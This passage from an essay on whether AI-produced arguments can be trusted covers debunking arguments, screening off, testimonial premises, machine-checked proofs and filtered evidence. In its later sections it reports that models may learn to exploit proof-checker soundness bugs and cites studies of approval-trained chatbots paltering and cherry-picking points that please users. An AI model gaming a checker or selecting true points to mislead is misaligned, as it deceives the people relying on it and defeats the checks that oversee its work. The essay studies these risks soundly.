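This premise, like the insensitivity premise, can be partly true. Suppose half the arguments a model presents are sound, and a reader's check passes 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. An argument that passes then has a 95% chance of being sound. If the check passed half of the unsound arguments, the chance would be 66%. If it passed 95% of them, the chance would be 50%, the same as without the check.

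Training could also do harm by making sound arguments rarer, even if it made the reader no easier to fool. If only a fifth of the model's arguments were sound, an argument that passed the 5% check would have an 83% chance of being sound instead of 95%. This matters much less with a more careful check. If the check passed only one unsound argument in a thousand, the chance would be above 99% even for that model.

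Premise 2 establishes the insensitive-check premise only if the reader checks arguments in the same way as the raters did. It isn't enough that the raters and the reader are all people, because an argument that fooled the raters might not fool a reader who checks it differently.

Casting out nines, an old shortcut for checking multiplication, shows why. You add up the digits of a number, then repeat with the result until one digit is left. The first factor in reply B gives 37, then 10, then 1. The second gives 64, then 10, then 1. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the product should also come down to 1, and 2^67 − 1 does (109, then 10, then 1). If the model had got one digit of a factor wrong, this check would have caught it, unless the model had written 0 for 9 or 9 for 0. But the check would have missed two swapped digits in a factor, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum.

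If all the raters checked factors by casting out nines, training would discourage most single-digit mistakes but not swapped digits. A reader who also cast out nines would then miss most of the remaining mistakes, so training would have made the insensitive-check premise close to true for that reader. A reader who multiplied in full would catch the swapped digits too. Whether real training teaches models to make the mistakes that real readers miss is an empirical question that the training history alone doesn't answer.

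### What debunking arguments are aimed at

Philosophers have mostly discussed debunking as it applies to people's own beliefs, especially moral beliefs that evolution or upbringing may have shaped. Srinivasan calls the worry behind debunking "genealogical anxiety", the fear that learning where our beliefs came from will undermine them.

The fact that a belief has a causal explanation is not by itself a reason for this anxiety. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Likewise, "You only believe it because you multiplied the factors" explains a reader's belief in reply B's conclusion without discrediting that belief.

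According to Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), a debunking argument needs two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains a person's belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is off track, and so is the reasoning of a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may hold their beliefs for off-track reasons.

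Kahane tests this on the suggestion that a skin disease explains Karl Marx's views on alienation. Marx may have had hidradenitis suppurativa, which is painful and said to cause self-loathing. Rejecting his views because of the disease would be the genetic fallacy, because Marx gave reasons for them and a critic has to find fault with those reasons. Even if the disease first gave Marx the idea, it might have led him to look for good reasons, which then kept him convinced.

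An off-track cause in a belief's history therefore debunks the belief only if it leaves no room for a process that tracks the truth. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics, or arrived at relativity, if he had been a more talented musician, and that this doesn't count against his belief in the theory. In reply B, training for approval may explain why the two factors appeared on the reader's screen, much as Einstein's modest musical talent may explain why he was doing physics. But the reader now believes the conclusion because of the multiplication, which tracks the truth.

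Kahane also distinguishes between whether a person's belief is justified and whether it could be. If Marx believed in alienation only because of his skin, his belief was unjustified even if good reasons for it were available. Likewise, a reader who accepts reply B after a glance could have a justified belief, but does not have one until they do the multiplication.

The multiplication settles the matter because everyone agrees how to do it. According to Kahane, moral arguments are different because reasons eventually run out and people have to rely on intuition. Suppose a model argues that a user owes her brother no apology because nobody should have to apologize for telling the truth. She can check the premise only by asking herself whether it seems right, and it may seem right partly because she doesn't want to apologize. A debunker who explains away that intuition may leave her with no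 reason to accept the premise.

Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, examines five arguments for doubting philosophical judgments because of their origins. According to one, a judgment is no more than 50% likely to be true, given its origins. Srinivasan responds with an example in which Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, reports that Liz is in Hawaii. If that were the only evidence, the chance that Mary was right would be 50%. But Srinivasan has just seen Liz in Oxford, so the chance is much lower. Similarly, a model's training history may determine how reliable its testimony is, but it doesn't determine what a reader who has other evidence should believe.

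A skeptic could object that the reader's evidence is only that the argument *seems* sound. Srinivasan replies that one could treat all evidence this way. The evidence that Liz is in Oxford, for example, would be only that someone *seems* to have seen her. Debunkers who want to remain confident about anything, including how developers train models, have to explain why they treat only some evidence this strictly.

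Srinivasan finds an argument from unreliability more promising. It is based on whether a person's method could easily have led to the opposite belief. Suppose someone who is bad at arithmetic guesses that 236 + 582 = 818. The belief could not have been false, since the sum could not have been anything else, but a guess could easily have produced a different answer. This test also suits reply B, whose conclusion could not have been false either. We can ask whether the reader's way of checking could easily have led them to accept wrong factors. Casting out nines could have, if the model was prone to swapping digits, but careful multiplication probably could not.

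### What counts as independent ground?

Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* compares two principles that bear on how much a reader must show to keep believing an argument that has passed a check. Under the first, you may keep a belief only if you have good reason to think it true. Under the second, you must give up a belief if you have good reason to think it mistaken. Vavova likens the first to treating beliefs as guilty until proven innocent, and the second to treating them as innocent until proven guilty.

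A good reason here has to be independent of whatever is in doubt. If somebody questions whether a check was reliable, it doesn't help to answer that the argument passed it. But with this requirement, the first principle would rule out nearly everything. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if all our senses are in doubt at once, we have nothing left to test them with. Vavova concludes that debunkers should use the second principle, which requires them to supply evidence of error.

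So the debunker has the burden of proving the insensitive-check premise. "How do you know the model didn't fool you?" is a fair question. Readers can't answer it without relying on their own reasoning, but that is no reason to give up a conclusion, because the same is true of a human author's argument.

Evidence of error can be ordinary. Vavova cites studies in which people judging otherwise identical CVs favored candidates with stereotypically white names over those with stereotypically Black names. Anyone who has ranked CVs can see that this is a reason to distrust their ranking, because they already believe that names don't matter. Similarly, a study would support the insensitive-check premise if it found that people like the reader, using the same kind of check, accepted many flawed arguments from models.

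A reader who learns of such a study can't answer it by rereading the argument and finding it convincing again, because the study gives reason to doubt that conviction. The reader can instead check the argument against something independent of the model, such as arithmetic learned at school or a document found elsewhere. A second explanation from the same model is much less independent, because the same training produced it.

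Srinivasan describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get answers that differ by a dollar. Many philosophers think each should suspend judgment until they have redone the sum or had independent confirmation. A harder case is a philosopher who makes a judgment about a puzzle and then thinks of a general principle that supports it. Srinivasan leaves open whether the principle is independent support. Someone who reads a persuasive argument for a four-day working week and then thinks of examples from their own job is in a similar position, because the argument may have influenced which examples came to mind. Vavova admits that philosophers who write about debunking have hardly explained what makes a reason independent.

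Evidence of error doesn't always require giving up on a subject. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents debunkers of morality with a dilemma: either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we do and can correct ourselves. Similarly, a reader who discovers that casting out nines, a quick check on multiplication, misses swapped digits can do the whole multiplication instead.

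### The reader's reasoning has a history too

A debunker might argue for the insensitive-check premise without citing studies of readers. Evolution shaped the human brain by rewarding survival and reproduction, and parents and teachers then trained it partly by rewarding what they liked. If being shaped by rewards for things other than truth is a problem for models, it should also be a problem for the people who check their arguments.

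This claim is weaker than it looks for arithmetic and everyday reasoning. Survival often depends on being right, and Vavova quotes W. V. Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing. Kahane likewise assumes that an evolutionary explanation of our senses has to mention that they are reliable. Children also learn to multiply from people who know the answers, and discover their mistakes when they count their change. The claim is more plausible for moral intuitions, because it is harder to say how being right about them would have helped our ancestors survive.

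If the argument succeeded, it would apply to the people who watched Cole multiply his factors on the board as much as to a reader of reply B, so it gives no reason to treat a model's argument worse than a mathematician's. It would also apply to the debunker, who has to use reasoning to judge that training for approval discredits an argument. If human history discredits all human reasoning, nobody has grounds for accepting that judgment. Vavova concludes more generally that the more of our beliefs a debunking argument casts doubt on, the fewer we have left for assessing it, and so the weaker it is likely to be.

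Srinivasan warns against dismissing skeptics too quickly on the grounds that their arguments undermine their own premises. Such an argument may still have a true conclusion, and it may show that our standards of knowledge conflict with each other. That conflict would be a serious problem for philosophy, and ignoring language models would not solve it.

More limited doubts about the reader are still reasonable. A user might ask a model whether he was right to shout at a colleague and get an argument that he was. Training for approval may have made the model more likely to produce a pleasing argument, and his wish to be in the right may make him check it less strictly. Neither possibility shows that the argument is unsound, but together they are a good reason to show it to someone who likes the colleague.

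## When does an argument stand without its speaker?

A reader who multiplies the two factors in reply B can ignore the fact that a model supplied them. Few arguments are so easy to separate from their source. Most include cited studies, figures and brief treatments of objections, so a reader can understand every sentence and still rely on the model for the truth of several. Simple probability theory shows when the source of an argument stops mattering, and how much it still matters to someone who has checked only part of the argument.

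### Screening off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, set out the idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a teenage delinquent. Neither gives reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears surprising claims about physics from David, who gives a detailed explanation with references, and from Ernie, whose argument skips several steps. Arthur again chooses 90% for David's claim and 10% for Ernie's.

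The numbers match, but new information changes them differently. If Barry and Charles both then present equally good, full technical cases, and Arthur understands them and looks up the references, Barry keeps at most a small advantage. If Arthur learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David keeps a large advantage, and it matters little whether they are both physicists or both clowns.

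Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is on, the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" the night, making it uninformative about the sidewalk.

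Truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain:

truth → argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments tend to accept the claim. A person who knows only that an expert believes something can reason backwards along the chain: there is probably a good argument for it, so it is probably true. A person who already has the argument doesn't need the expert to reveal that one exists. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given",

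P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Put another way, once the reader has the argument, the expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A model's assertion can take the expert's place in this chain. Reply A contains only the assertion. Reply B contains the argument, so a reader who has done the multiplication should be equally confident whether the factors came from Cole, a chatbot or an anonymous note. Reply C mentions an argument without giving it, so the reader is still reasoning backwards from the model's word.

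Yudkowsky applies the equation to bad arguments too. If Ernie has given everything that persuaded him, and it is unconvincing, learning that he is a physicist should not make his claim more credible. This is less true of language models. A model's answer may depend more on its training text than on the reasons printed with it, so the truth can influence the answer without going through those reasons. For example, a model might answer that a number is not prime and give two wrong factors. The argument is worthless, but the answer is still evidence if the model is usually right about whether a number is prime, even when it gets the factors wrong.

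### Conditions and concessions

The equation assumes that the reader has the whole argument. The speaker must not have left out any steps, every premise must have support independent of the speaker, and the reader must be able to follow each step well enough to notice a mistake. Yudkowsky writes that a technical argument is just "impressive noises" to someone who can't follow it, and that whether such a person should believe it depends on who is making it.

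People can easily think they have followed an argument when they haven't. A reader who commented on the essay in 2024 had listened to many popular cranks, and thought the cranks won debates partly because audiences overrated their own ability to follow technical arguments. A single flawed step can invalidate a proof, and someone who checks most of the steps may miss it.

Yudkowsky concedes that authority never loses all its weight, partly because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. This doesn't matter for reply B, because a valid deductive argument stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, and no later discovery can undo a multiplication. But most everyday arguments only make their conclusions probable, and one new fact can overturn them. For example, a model might argue that a user with a headache should take ibuprofen, because it relieves most headaches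 and the dose on the packet is safe for most adults. Both premises are true, but a pharmacist would have asked whether the user takes blood thinners, which make ibuprofen much more dangerous. Checking the premises wouldn't reveal that missing question, so the user still has a reason to care whether the advice came from a pharmacist.

Some steps also need trained intuition. A radiologist may say that a shadow on an X-ray is typical of an old fracture. The patient can see the shadow but cannot tell that it is typical. Yudkowsky's example is E. T. Jaynes, a physicist with fifty more years of experience in Bayesian probability than Yudkowsky. If the two made the same statement about Bayesian probability, Jaynes would deserve slightly more belief. But a better argument can easily outweigh that difference. Yudkowsky once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

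In the first comment under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases are rare. Only a few technical fields have audiences able to follow them, and even there people seldom bother to present them. An apparently complete case is often a small fraction of what convinced the person presenting it. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that people usually give authority too much credit when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves. The 2024 commenter thought that much of the public now gives authority too little credit.

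Hanson's objection limits how often anyone can use the equation, but it does not show that the equation is wrong. With most of a model's arguments, the reader is somewhere between Arthur listening to Barry's bare claim and Arthur checking Barry's references. So it matters which parts of the argument still depend on the model's word.

### Testimony inside arguments

Testimonial premises are easy to miss because a model writes them in the same style as everything else.

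A reader who does not look up a cited study has only the model's word that it exists and supports the claim. A reader who reads the study relies on the researchers instead, which is usually an improvement, since they had to describe what they did. But several citations may all depend on one source. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), by the LessWrong contributor TsviBT, gives an example in which David decides that people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. David does not know that Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve.

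A model can produce "37%" as easily as "many", so a statistic can look measured even if nobody measured it. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday, it gave three exact dates, all wrong.

Models also report observations. When a programming agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", it describes an event that the user did not see. The user can check this report by running the tests again. A statement such as "users in online forums generally find this product reliable" is harder to check, because the user doesn't know which forums the model drew on.

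The hardest premise to check may be "there is no good objection to this". To verify it, a reader would have to consider every objection, including those that nobody has mentioned. A more modest version, "the main objection is the cost, but the cost is falling", is only half checkable. The reader can look up the cost but has to trust the model that it is the main objection. Any argument that weighs considerations against each other needs a premise like this, even if the model never states it, because the conclusion follows only if nothing important is missing. (Choosing only the sound points on one side can mislead a reader who verifies all of them.)

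### Ten premises, three of them on trust

Suppose a model advises a household to replace its gas boiler with a heat pump because the switch will save money. The argument has ten premises and needs all of them. The household can check seven against its own paperwork: its gas use, its gas price, its electricity price, the installer's quote, the grant it can get, the cost of the boiler's service contract, and the interest its savings earn. It takes the other three on the model's word: how efficiently such pumps ran in a field trial, what repairs cost on average, and how forecasters expect fuel prices to change.

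Suppose the seven premises are certain and the other three are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect how likely the others are. If each of the three is 90% likely, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If each is 60% likely, the probability is only 22%. The seven good premises can't make up for a false one among the other three, though the household may feel that it has verified most of the argument. If an argument has seven independent premises that rest on testimony, each 90% likely, at least one of them is probably false.

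The three premises may not be independent, since they all came from the same model. If the model took them from one report, they might all be true or all be false together. The probability that all three hold would then be 90% instead of 73% if each premise is 90% likely to be true, and 60% instead of 22% if each is 60% likely. If the mistakes overlapped as little as possible, the probabilities would be 70% and zero.

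These are the probabilities that the argument works, not that its conclusion is true. The heat pump might save money even if the repair figure is wrong. If it has a 50% chance of saving money when the argument fails, the household should put the overall chance at 86% in the 90% case (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5) and 61% in the 60% case. So an argument that probably contains a false premise can still be a modest reason to believe its conclusion.

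The seven checked premises might also be evidence about the other three. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a source's reliability when nothing is known about it beforehand. After seven correct claims out of seven, it gives the next one a probability of (7 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 89%. But this assumes that the next claim is like the previous seven. The premises a household can't check are often obscure, and Magnus warned that a chatbot's knowledge may also run out on obscure matters. And if the household typed its own gas bill into the chat, the model's repeating it correctly isn't evidence that the model is reliable.

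Checking one more premise can make the whole argument much more likely to hold. If each of the three premises is 60% likely and the household confirms the repair costs, the chance rises from 22% to 36%.

### Does text screen off thought?

TsviBT argues in an essay that "text does not screen off thought", against a claim that sounds much like Yudkowsky's. On that claim, if two people think differently but publish identical texts, the difference in thought cannot matter, since a reader meets only the text. TsviBT replies that readers use a text to learn about the mind that produced it. They want to ask what the writer meant by a term and which alternatives the writer rejected, and to see how the writer's view changes as new evidence comes in. They also remember who has been right before, and a writer who makes an assertion puts some reputation at risk.

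According to TsviBT, nobody staked a reputation on a language model's text in 2025, and nobody could cross-examine the thinker. TsviBT therefore says that a person who publishes such text as though someone wrote it is "making me interact with nothing". TsviBT also argues that if people who share a model's surprising claims haven't investigated them, they don't know enough to share them, and if they have, they could write something better themselves.

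Much of this concerns what people want from conversation beyond finding out whether a statement is true, while Yudkowsky's equation is only about truth. TsviBT's argument about truth rests on the observation that most of what people tell each other is hard to verify independently. That is a good reason to care who supplied a premise that the reader takes on testimony, but not who supplied a step that the reader has verified.

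A commenter on the essay illustrated the difference with two imaginary posts. One consists of a 2,000-digit number that readers can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. A number that led back to itself without passing through 1 would refute the conjecture, and readers could check this by running the procedure on a computer. The other post is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model had invented both posts, the accounts would be worthless, but the number would be as valuable as before.

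The commenter placed a real post, which its author had written with a model's help, between these extremes. The post included a remark about the views of people the author knew and another about the author's teenage years. A reader can't check such remarks by reasoning, so a person has to vouch for them. But a reader who has verified every step of a proof can believe its conclusion without asking its author anything, though the author's answers may help the reader understand it.

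TsviBT also wrote that no mind was carrying out investigations behind a model's text. Commenters objected that models already looked things up and corrected themselves when given hard tasks. TsviBT answered that this wasn't the sort of investigation that creates new concepts. That claim is harder to defend now that models have settled famous open problems in mathematics, but the value of a proof doesn't depend on whether TsviBT is right.

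A company can supply some of what TsviBT finds missing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's AI system generated the mathematical arguments and that OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. Readers who cannot follow the proofs can then track OpenAI's reputation and complain to the company.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

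Few people can verify a long proof in advanced mathematics by hand. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A relatively small program, the kernel, then checks every step against fixed rules of logic. This check does not depend on the author's reputation or how persuasive the proof sounds. If the author skips a step, either the check fails or the gap appears in a list of the proof's assumptions.

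Formal verification can relieve readers of having to trust even a great mathematician. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Someone who verified every line of those two but took the construction on trust would have accepted a false premise.

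Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean helps, because they amount to one mistake among roughly 400 manuscripts without code. A better reason to expect Lean to catch a sign error is that its kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, and a wrong sign usually produces such a step.

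Anthropic's work on the invariant subspace problem, published on December 2, 2026, is a purer example. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, any linear transformation with complex numbers moves the points of some line only along that line. The line is an invariant subspace. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, and it can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, meaning a linear transformation that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it includes every point that its own points approach. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator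 that has no such subspace.

A reader who relied on authority alone might have believed the opposite. Per Enflo, who published a counterexample for the wider class of Banach spaces in 1987, released a paper in 2023 claiming that every such operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace. Charles Neville made the same claim that year. Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), points out that both claims are false if Anthropic's theorem is true. It rebuilt the Lean proof on its own computer and ran three checkers, all of which accepted the proof. So a reader can side with a chatbot against one of the problem's leading experts without considering which of them is more trustworthy.

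### Trusting the checker

Buzzard mentions a past "soundness bug" in Lean, the kind that could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Models are sometimes good at finding ways to earn a reward without doing the task, so a model trained to produce proofs the kernel accepts might learn to exploit such a bug.

A debunker could therefore still defend the insensitive-check premise, that the check would have passed the argument whether or not it was sound. For a machine-checked proof, this is a claim about software that people can test. Go Check Yourself used three separate checkers, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a mistake in the code of one need not appear in the others. The auditors also ran the Rust checker with one of the proof's standard assumptions disallowed, and it correctly rejected the proof. A checker that accepted everything would have a likelihood ratio of 1.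 The Lean Kernel Arena tests independent checkers on a shared set of examples, and its organizers especially want to add examples that a checker should reject.

Checking a proof by machine still requires some trust in ordinary computing. Lean's Comparator tool checks that a submitted proof proves the required statement and uses only permitted assumptions. Its documentation lists what users must trust, including the kernel, the operating system, the hardware, and the sandbox that keeps the submitted code from interfering with the check.

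Readers who do not run a checker also have to trust whoever did. Anthropic's invariant subspace proof is 3,753 lines of Lean, short enough for many people to rerun. But when the company asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes a 17.4-million-line proof, accepted by six checkers, that settles a question from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

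For most people, "the checker accepted it" is therefore another premise taken on testimony. It is a much better one than "the model says it is true", because anyone with a big enough computer can try to refute it.

### Trusting the statement

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the danger that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The Lean version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since no proof of the statement would pass. A statement that differed from the intended one but was true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

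Without the word "closed", the invariant subspace problem has the opposite answer, because every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace of some kind. Start with any nonzero point, apply the operator repeatedly, and take all finite combinations of the results. The operator maps this collection into itself, but the collection is too small to fill the space. When Go Check Yourself deleted "closed" from the formal statement, Anthropic's proof stopped working. The paper also confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. A theorem about Banach spaces would have repeated what Enflo had shown in the 1980s.

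The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines warn that anyone can name a statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains statements of several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and its maintainers have compared these statements with the originals. For anything else, the guidelines call for an expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

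Checking the definitions behind a formal statement can be a lot of work. Buzzard found that a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully.

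Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI's model offered a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, so a reader who assumed this from the phrase "with Lean code" would have supplied the false premise themselves.

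A proof checker may likewise verify only part of a famous result. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof checker Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims in the papers that infinitely many exist, which the accepted proof does not establish.

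### The proof that people read

Most readers of a mathematical argument read it in English, and a Lean proof of the same theorem does not necessarily show that the English argument works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

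Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the printed paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. To bound certain derivatives of a function, the paper uses four additional derivatives, whereas the code uses five. Another estimate in the code has a different form and a different proof. The Lean code still proves the theorem. The researchers' point is that Lean has not shown the printed argument to be right, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

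Someone has to compare the two versions, and that may mean relying on the model's testimony again. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic left the comparison to AI models, according to its own paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Readers who want to know only whether the hypothesis is false can ignore that comparison, but those who want to learn from the printed proof why it is false are relying on the models' judgment unless they check it themselves.

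People can do the comparison when the proof is shorter. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step account of Claude's operator with no invariant subspace, so a trained reader can now follow the construction on paper.

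## Can a set of sound arguments mislead because of how it was chosen?

Few everyday questions have a provable answer, so a model offers considerations instead. A user who asks whether to accept a job offer might be told that the pay is good, the commute is short, and the company is growing. The user may confirm all of this and still make a mistake, because the model left out that the last three people in the job resigned within a year. Filtered evidence is evidence that someone presents because it supports a particular conclusion, and it can mislead even when all of it is true.

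### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky gives the example of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Buyers can't look inside, but they have clues, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond than on an empty one. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer to persuade buyers that it holds the diamond. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, adds that the law forbids this arguer to lie but not to leave things out. The arguer therefore mentions only the signs that favor box B, including its blue stamp. If buyers simply added up what they heard, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make them believe anything.

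Yudkowsky's solution is for buyers to consider both the sign and why they are hearing about it. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and a listener thinks these equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking, the listener should be 89% confident that the coin favors heads. If the speaker was listing every flip that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the listener's confidence should be 6%.

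### Three points out of ten

The same reasoning applies to a list of arguments. Suppose ten considerations bear on a claim. Each favors the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The reader starts at even odds.

If someone draws three of the ten at random and all three favor the claim, the likelihood ratio is

(0.6 / 0.4)³ = 3.375,

and the reader's belief should rise from 50% to 77%.

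Now suppose an arguer looks at all ten and displays three favorable ones whenever at least three exist. The arguer can do this for 98.8% of true claims, but also for 83.3% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore

0.988 / 0.833 ≈ 1.19,

and the reader's belief should rise only to 54%. A reader who mistakes the arguer's selection for a random draw will be 77% confident when 54% is justified.

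The three points are equally true in both cases, and a reader who checks them will find nothing wrong. The cases differ in the other seven considerations, which only the arguer has seen. Yudkowsky's rule that an argument screens off its source doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the reader has the whole argument.

So a reader can reasonably give a model's list less weight because of how the model came to produce it, even without finding a mistake in any item. The origin of a list affects how well it represents the evidence, so this is not the genetic fallacy. It would still be a fallacy to conclude that box B has no blue stamp, or that a blue stamp means nothing, just because a hired arguer pointed it out.

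### Why one proof is enough

The way a proof was chosen does not weaken it if the proof is valid and the reader knows its premises are true. Cole went through a long list of candidates before he found the factors of 2^67 − 1, and he showed his audience only the pair that worked. They lost nothing by not seeing the failed candidates, because those could not count against a correct multiplication.

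Someone who wanted to persuade them that the number was prime could have built a cumulative case, in which many points each add some support. That person could truthfully say that the number is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, or any of more than ten million other primes. Each of these facts slightly favors the conclusion that the number is prime, but the list omits the fact that the number is divisible by 193,707,721, its smallest prime factor, which proves that it is not prime.

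Most advice and most arguments about history and policy are cumulative cases. A reader who has checked every point in such a case still has a reason to ask how the model chose those points.

### Do models select their points?

Training for approval could turn a model into a clever arguer if people like hearing points that support their side. Liang and colleagues measured a related habit, paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. Training for approval increased paltering by 57.8% in their simulated shop, but by only 4.1% on a set of political questions.

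In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recorded which points a chatbot raised in about 10,000 conversations. They gave 1,510 Americans a series of decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide savings between a bank account and shares. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then, for some of the decisions, chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before deciding. The ordinary version of the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. When the researchers sent similar opening messages to 102 other models, the average model was about as one-sided.

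This chatbot filtered its points only partly, since 38% of them went against the participant's leaning. Talking to it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chat to push people further in the direction they already favored. On questions with a correct answer, the chat also made people slightly more accurate.

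Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it, as a reader of the three points should. Two of their other findings fit this explanation. Choices converged less among people who rarely used AI, who may not know that chatbots tend to take their side. Choices also converged less when the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive than people were used to, though they still did not diverge.

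People were much worse at discovering a rule when they saw only examples that fitted their own ideas. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a participant might guess something narrower, such as "each number is 2 more than the last". One version of a chatbot then gave only examples that fitted that guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These examples all obeyed the true rule, but none could show the participant that the guess was too narrow.

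Only 8.4% of these participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Among participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose examples, 5.9% found it. Participants in both the ordinary and the confirming groups still became more confident in their guesses.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants knew they were hearing opinions about a choice. People looking for a rule may assume that a chatbot picks its examples impartially, in which case they have no reason to discount those examples.

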